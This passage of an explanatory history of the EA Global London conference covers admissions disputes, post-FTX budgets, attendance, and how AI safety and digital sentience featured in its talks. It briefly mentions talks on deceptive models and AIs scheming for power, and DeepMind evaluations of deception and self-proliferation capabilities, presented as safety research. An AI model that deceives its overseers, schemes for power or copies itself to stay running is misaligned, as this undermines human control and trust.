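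The closest AI parallel from London is much weaker. Frances Lorenz was trying to build a community of people interested in AI safety when she flew in from Canada for the 2021 conference, where she first met the EA community in person. Sawyer Bernath, who then ran BERI, an organisation that supports research on existential risk, saw what she was doing and got in touch to offer advice. Lorenz remembers this as an example of how much people wanted to help, but she doesn't say what came of the advice. She joined the EA Global team in 2023.

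A stronger example comes from another conference, EAGxSingapore in 2022. One attendee said in Rodriguez's survey that without it they would never have received funding for independent alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). They also said they would not have had the courage to apply to SERI MATS, a training programme for such researchers, which accepted them. Similar accounts from London would be useful because this attendee named a specific step and said what would have happened otherwise, although this too is one person's recollection.

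### Who should get in

Sempere worried that the conference had let in too many people. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that it should let in everyone who wanted to come. He doubted that anybody could reliably pick out promising people, and he thought some good candidates never applied because they didn't want to take a place from someone more deserving.

Eli Nathan, who led EA Global at the time, replied for CEA that admitting one applicant doesn't take a place from another, because the organisers admit everyone above a fixed bar. Readers quickly pointed out that CEA's acceptance email asked people to say if they couldn't come, so that their spot could go to someone else. Nathan said the template was out of date and changed it.

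His main reason for keeping the bar was its effect on conversations. Attendees consistently say that one-on-ones are the most useful part, and he thought people new to EA would often do better to learn the basics first, just as he would want to learn some machine learning before going to a conference on it. He also worried about losing senior attendees, and said that people do complain about openness but rarely in public, because complaining sounds elitist. A bar also lets the team keep out people who have caused trouble before.

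Alexander didn't see how admitting more people would hurt sought-after attendees. He argued that an expert on plant-based meat at EA Global is already surrounded by AI researchers, epidemiologists and economists, and has to choose meetings carefully. He suggested opening the conference but restricting access to the networking app. Nathan replied that many good conversations happen by chance, outside the app, and that having two classes of attendee would cause more hurt feelings than the current system. He liked the idea of separate conferences on subjects such as AI safety, but CEA had no capacity to run them.

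They also disagreed about how much rejections harm the movement. Alexander supposed that the organisers reject 1,000 people a year, that 5% of those leave the movement in anger or discouragement, and that another 5% drift away who would have stayed if they had attended, for a total of 100 people lost a year. He said he had made up the numbers. His figure of 1,000 rejections was too low for 2022. *EA Global admissions bar* gives 5,988 applicants and an approval rate of 76% for that year's three conferences, so the organisers turned down about 1,440. The two 5% figures remain guesses, and Nathan said the organisers had found the discouragement effect to be real but relatively small.

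He was more concerned about people who never apply, and on this point the two sides disagreed less than it seemed. One reader wrote that she had not applied for years because she assumed that "Everyone Knows" only professionals and well-known people get in, although she still had a name tag from 2018 that listed her as a speaker. Applications fell to 4,036 in 2023 and 3,460 in 2024, also for three conferences a year. The organisers came to suspect that the conferences' reputation for being hard to get into was partly responsible, along with smaller travel budgets and little marketing, and they published their approval rates to encourage people to apply.

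At San Francisco in 2022, 53% of attendees wanted the conference to stay the same size, 34% wanted more people and 14% wanted fewer, but people who had been turned away were not asked. Size alone doesn't seem to ruin the event, since *A reflection on EA Global London 2025* reports that the largest EA Global so far was also the one attendees were most likely to recommend. That conference still had an admissions bar, so we can learn little from it about what an open one would be like.

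### After FTX

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. Around the new year CEA warned that it would probably spend less on events. It gave three reasons: FTX had collapsed, Open Philanthropy had less money, partly because of the stock market, and grant-makers now had more projects to choose from.

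The most obvious cut was to travel grants. CEA had been paying for people to travel to any EA conference they were accepted to, but it now told applicants to plan as if they would get nothing. One reader pointed out that the grants had been offsetting the cost of slow admissions decisions. Several Australians had applied about 90 days before the London or San Francisco conference in 2022 and heard back only 30 to 40 days before it, when flights cost more.

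London 2023 was too far along for a real change of plan, because the organisers had booked the venue and much of the set-up before the collapse. Eli Nathan published the budget that August:

| Item | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Catering | £739,680 | 38% |
| Venue | £532,918 | 27% |
| Audiovisual and recording | £170,976 | 9% |
| Travel grants | £110,000 | 6% |
| Printing and signs | £106,658 | 5% |
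| Production company | £98,810 | 5% |
| Furniture hire | £33,611 | 2% |
| Other | £161,317 | 8% |
| **Total** | **£1,953,970** | |

With about 1,500 attendees, this comes to roughly £1,300 each. Salaries and other overheads would add about a quarter. Most large venues require organisers to use their in-house caterers, who charge more as a result. For the Boston conference later that year, the organisers paid $8 for a cup of tea.

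Nathan hoped to keep most of the value at about 75% of the cost. The team planned to serve about three meals over a weekend instead of five or six, choose cheaper venues and charge more for tickets. It had already dropped dinner at the Bay Area conference in February 2023, which made the event a bit worse but left the numbers of meetings and connections about the same. It also recorded fewer talks because few people watched them online, so there is less of a public record of what speakers said.

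CEA's *Midyear update* (2023) reports 2,695 attendees across the Bay Area and London conferences, more than the organisers had expected. They had thought the loss of travel grants would shrink each 2023 conference to perhaps 1,000 people.

Some readers of the budget thought the money could do more good elsewhere. One calculated that $2,000, roughly what EA Global spent on a single attendee, would hire a London pub for an evening for a hundred people, and argued that each of them would surely get more than 1% of the benefit of attending the conference. Rodriguez answered that the movement could do both, and that experts will travel to speak to hundreds of people but not to a roomful.

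When asked how EA Global compared with 80,000 Hours in career changes per dollar, Nathan said the team did not measure this, although he thought they should aim for roughly that. They tracked connections, attendance and ratings instead. He conceded that online conferences were so cheap that CEA might run nothing else if connections per dollar were the only goal. He thought that would be a mistake, because people seem much less likely to make a big career change after a weekend of video calls.

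## The 2024 and 2025 editions: a record size and a changed AI field

In 2024 the organisers moved the London conference to the InterContinental hotel at the O2, on the Greenwich peninsula. CEA's *Review of EA Global Bay Area 2024 (Global Catastrophic Risks)* (2024) gives the dates as 31 May to 2 June. The new venue was much cheaper than Tobacco Dock. In an update on event costs, CEA (2024) reported spending $1.7 million on the venue and catering for about 1,500 people in 2023, and $800,000 for about 1,400 in 2024. Across the series, the organisers also served fewer meals, as planned, and hired someone to do production work they had previously contracted out.

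The 2025 conference, at the same hotel, was the largest EA Global so far, with attendance up 12% to 1,596. After subtracting attendees' contributions, it cost CEA around $850 per attendee, or about $1.4 million in total. The average net cost per attendee across all EA Globals had been about $1,900 in 2023 and $1,300 in 2024. That earlier drop was partly due to attendees' contributions, which rose from about $282,000 to $675,000.

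*A reflection on EA Global London* calls the 2025 conference the most cost-effective EA Global in several years. But this refers only to the cost per attendee, which doesn't measure whether anyone did anything differently afterwards.

### Was 9.07 a record?

The 523 people who answered the 2025 survey rated their likelihood of recommending the conference at 9.07 out of 10 on average. The organisers called this their highest score ever, although they had reported 9.1 for people who attended London in person in 2021. The 2021 figure is also better supported, because about 74% of in-person attendees, or roughly 670 people, answered that year, compared with 33% in 2025.

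One possible explanation is that the organisers' records hold a single score for 2021 that includes the online attendees, who rated the event 8.1. That would bring the 2021 average down to about 8.8. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) makes the safer claim that satisfaction in 2025 was the highest "in the last 4 years", which leaves out 2021.

The scores of 9.07 and 9.1 are practically the same, and rounding alone could account for the gap. More importantly, the in-person conference had grown by about 700 people since 2021 with no visible drop in satisfaction among those who answered. This doesn't settle Sempere's worry about dilution, because happy newcomers could keep the average high even if senior attendees got less out of the conference.

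### Growth after two lean years

The record followed a moderate decline in engagement with most of CEA's programmes in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, according to Li and colleagues, engagement grew by 20–25% at every level of involvement that CEA tracks, against a target of 7.5–10%. These levels range from clicking on a newsletter link to holding a job that CEA classes as high-impact. CEA's spending rose by only 0.4% on a like-for-like basis.

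London grew more slowly than EA Global as a whole. The number of people who came to at least one EA Global rose 28%, from 2,294 to 2,943. Li and colleagues say two changes in particular helped: CEA moved its East Coast conference to New York and sent more emails encouraging people to sign up.

Li and colleagues also say that CEA didn't change the admissions bar. This is hard to reconcile with CEA's update from the end of 2024, which mentions a lower bar for people with useful skills but little background in EA. Perhaps they mean that the bar stayed the same during 2025, or that the newcomers were just as promising in other ways. Still, CEA would probably have rejected some of the 2025 attendees a few years earlier.

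Zach and Oscar (2026), CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, mention a journalist who wanted to write in early 2025 that EA wasn't dead, but had no data to support this. CEA now has some data, but it measures contact with CEA's own programmes, which is only a rough guide to the state of the movement.

London 2026 took place at the InterContinental again. The organisers had announced the dates as 29–31 May in *robertharling's quick takes*. It is unclear whether attendance passed 1,596.

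### How much of the programme was about AI?

The recordings are only a rough guide. For 2023 and 2024, the fullest list is Bergman's *EAG Talks*, a podcast feed of conference talks. The table shows it alongside the earlier EA Forum lists.

| Edition | Recordings listed | About AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | at least 25 | 4 |
| 2019 | 12 | at least 2, probably 3 |
| 2023 | 11 | 2 |
| 2024 | 10 | 1, plus 1 partly |

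The lists of talks are incomplete and may understate AI's share, which never exceeds about a quarter and doesn't grow even after ChatGPT made AI a prominent subject. The 2024 list lacks a DeepMind researcher's talk on testing AI models, which another podcast directory carries. The organisers had also planned to give about half of that year's content to AI and other global catastrophic risks, but only two of the ten listed sessions clearly fit, one on AI and one with survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Four were about global poverty and development. The plan may have changed, but it's more likely that the list is a poor sample.

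In the 2023 list, by contrast, six of the eleven sessions dealt with catastrophic risks or the long-term future, including nuclear war, biological weapons and conflict between great powers. Sessions on catastrophic risk were often not about AI, so the half planned for these topics in 2024 isn't a measure of AI's share.

There is no usable count for 2025. The organisers' highlights include Toby Ord, the economist Rachel Glennerster, a panel on insect farming and a talk on AI consciousness, but they chose these to show the range of the programme. Even a complete list of talks would leave out the one-on-one meetings, where most of the conversations about AI probably took place.

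CEA limited its February 2024 Bay Area conference to global catastrophic risks, and many of the recorded talks were about AI safety, including talks on deceptive models and on AIs that might scheme for power. CEA dropped the restriction for 2025 because it wanted to promote EA's principles rather than a particular cause, and because a large majority of the 2024 attendees said they would have come without it.

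Zach Robinson, who had become CEA's chief executive that February, explained this approach in his opening talk at London 2024. CEA could have chosen differently, since its board had been open to other directions when it was looking for a new chief executive. The audience seems to have liked hearing it. Robinson's 2024 and 2025 London openings tied for the second-highest number of positive mentions of any EA Global session in two years of feedback, according to Oscar and Robinson himself.

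CEA did give AI more attention elsewhere in its events work. In 2022 it had nobody to run separate AI conferences, but by August 2025 Ollie Rodriguez was its AI Events Program Lead, according to *10 Years of EA Global*. Attendance at CEA's Summit on Existential Security, an event for people working on existential risks, grew from 168 in 2023 to 213 in 2024.

### Testing models, and asking whether they matter

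Mary Phuong was the DeepMind researcher missing from the list. Her half-hour talk, *DeepMind frontier safety* (Phuong, 2024), covered the company's tests for dangerous capabilities and its Frontier Safety Framework.

The tests check whether a model could do serious harm if it tried to, or if a user wanted it to. In a paper that March, Phuong and her colleagues had tested Google's Gemini 1.0 models in four areas:

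- persuasion and deception
- cybersecurity
- self-proliferation, meaning whether a model could copy itself and get the resources to keep running
- reasoning about itself and its own situation

DeepMind's evaluations found no strong dangerous capabilities, but some early warning signs. Two weeks before the conference, DeepMind published a framework that sets capability levels at which a model might do severe harm without extra protection. DeepMind regularly tests its models to detect when one is approaching such a level.

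In 2018, Garfinkel had mostly had a book and some essays to examine, but six years later Phuong could describe experiments that measured how dangerous a commercial model was. The results didn't show that Garfinkel had been wrong, since the models were not yet very dangerous.

The AI session on Bergman's list addressed which countries get a say in the rules for AI, a question that Leung's case for companies had largely left aside. Cecil Abungu, a doctoral student at Cambridge, and Roberto Tinoco, a Colombian lawyer, argued that the world can manage the risks of AI only if countries in the Global South take an active part in shaping those rules.

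Another 2024 panel discussed whether invertebrates and AI systems could have interests that deserve consideration. Patrick Butlin, a philosopher at Oxford who had previously worked at FHI, covered the prospects for artificial sentience. In 2025 Arvo Munoz Moran returned to the subject with early results from the Digital Consciousness Model, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities built to estimate how likely a given AI system is to be conscious. The model combines the evidence under several competing theories of consciousness. The results published in early 2026 weighed against the language models of 2024 being conscious, but not decisively, and much less strongly than they did for simpler AI systems.

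Munoz Moran had presented the early results in London a week before, at a smaller event called AI, Animals, & Digital Minds. Sentient Futures, which ran it, counted roughly 115 people at University College London on 30 May 2025, and up to 60 over the following two days at an "unconference", where participants propose the sessions.

The speakers there disagreed about basic questions. Adrià Moret pointed out that restricting an AI's behaviour and training it with rewards may make it safer for humans but could harm the AI, if it can be harmed. Nick Bostrom, speaking by video, worried about making too much depend on consciousness, because companies could deny that their systems were conscious whenever it suited them. The philosopher David Pearce thought digital sentience was unlikely in the near term. Afterwards the organisers wanted more policymakers and, above all, more people with expertise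 in AI, so the event had not yet brought animal advocates together with the people who build the models.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse gave the closing session of EA Global. They discussed how effective altruism relates to AI safety, and its broader importance. More than 400 people came, about a quarter of the conference's attendees, and some had to stand along the walls.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that March, the two had argued that AI capable of speeding up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, and that keeping AI under control would be only one of the resulting problems. Others include new weapons of mass destruction, dictators who rely on AI rather than on human supporters, and how to treat digital beings. If the two are right, EA has plenty to do on AI that AI safety researchers are not already doing.

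### The Oxford researchers move on

FHI, the Oxford institute that supplied most of the early AI speakers, closed on 16 April 2024, about six weeks before that year's conference. According to FHI, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. GovAI had left the university in 2021 and continued as an independent non-profit.

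Meanwhile, the British government had started hiring. It set up a taskforce on advanced AI in 2023 and turned it into AISI that November, around the time of its international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

Two of the early London speakers took jobs on opposite sides of this new arrangement. Allan Dafoe joined DeepMind, where by early 2025 he was director of frontier safety and governance. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of AISI, according to The AI Summit London's *Speakers*. Leung had wanted companies to lead, but her 2018 talk had also called for outside checks, so her move to a government body that tests their models need not mean she changed her mind.

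Phuong is the clearest example of a DeepMind speaker at the 2024 conference. Nobody on the lists of London recordings for 2023 and 2024 is identified as representing AISI. The nearest connection is David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, who gave a talk in May 2023 on whether EA had made mistakes in its approach to AI safety. A few months later he was helping the government's taskforce plan its research. Rory Stewart, the former minister on the 2024 list, spoke about foreign aid. AISI staff met MIT FutureTech during the team's 2026 visit, but that meeting doesn't show that the conference influenced British policy.

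Some journalists have worried about other ways EA influences that policy. In September 2023 Politico reported that people with ties to EA were helping shape Rishi Sunak's plans for AI. Critics objected that a small group with unusual views was directing attention towards human extinction and away from harm AI was already doing.

The best reply is probably that the government had few other people to choose from. The field was tiny when Garfinkel counted it in 2018, and many of the people in it had some connection to EA. Five years later, a government that wanted experts on catastrophic risks from AI was bound to hire some of them. This explains the connections, but it doesn't answer the critics' main complaint, because the government also chose which risks to hire experts on.

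### Jobs, advice and money

Three or four months after each conference, the organisers ask attendees what came of it. Only about 5–10% reply, so the stories that CEA published from London 2024 come from perhaps 70 to 140 people, and CEA picked them as illustrations. Two were about AI:

- Someone who was building a team for an event on AI governance found another member of the team in London, and invited a second person to apply for an open position.
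- Someone at a think tank working on European AI policy was preparing a response on the EU's AI Act, and got valuable feedback from people at AI labs, other think tanks, and METR and Apollo, which both test AI models.

The second story shows how the conference can help people in AI policy, who would normally need weeks to arrange that many meetings. But it doesn't show whether the response changed, let alone the law.

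The other London stories were about charity and community work. One attendee met a donor who gave about $35,000 to their farmed animal organisation, and estimated a 5% chance that they would have met otherwise. Another, who had been only 50% likely to apply, became co-director of a national EA group. Twelve people pledged at the event to give away 10% of their income, and another 23 took a trial pledge.

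The most detailed account of someone getting a job through London 2025 comes from Bentham's Bulldog (2025), a blogger who writes mainly about animals. *The Unparalleled Awesomeness of Effective Altruism Conferences* describes a weekend spent largely with people who work on shrimp, insects and caged hens, and mentions AI alignment once, in a list of possible careers. The blogger also met MacAskill, who gave advice on how to become a useful public intellectual.

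A year later, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wrote in *EAG London 2026* that he had contacted MacAskill before the 2025 conference mostly on a whim. The blogger then spent time around Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works on how the world should prepare for advanced AI, and eventually applied and got a job there. The blogger thinks this probably wouldn't have happened without the meeting. The conference may be only partly responsible, since the first message came before it.

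There are now also follow-up events for people already in the field. Catherine Tran and three others hosted *Reflect & Connect*, a morning for EA Global attendees who work in AI safety to decide what to do next. It was probably held after the 2026 conference, and it was full, with 55 people signed up.

The growth of AI companies may also change how much the cost of these conferences matters. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people shouldn't stay away to save CEA money. The blogger thinks a 5% chance of finding a high-impact career is easily worth $1,000, and that with money now coming in from Anthropic, EA needs people to run good projects more than it needs funds. In the comments, the blogger guessed that EA would have about $50 billion a year to spend. A reader, Kestrel, put the current figure at roughly $1 billion and replied that even $50 billion would be tiny compared with the need. Ending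 extreme poverty with cash transfers, Kestrel said, would cost around $300 billion a year. Kestrel still thought that people who want to improve the world effectively should attend an EA Global to work out how.
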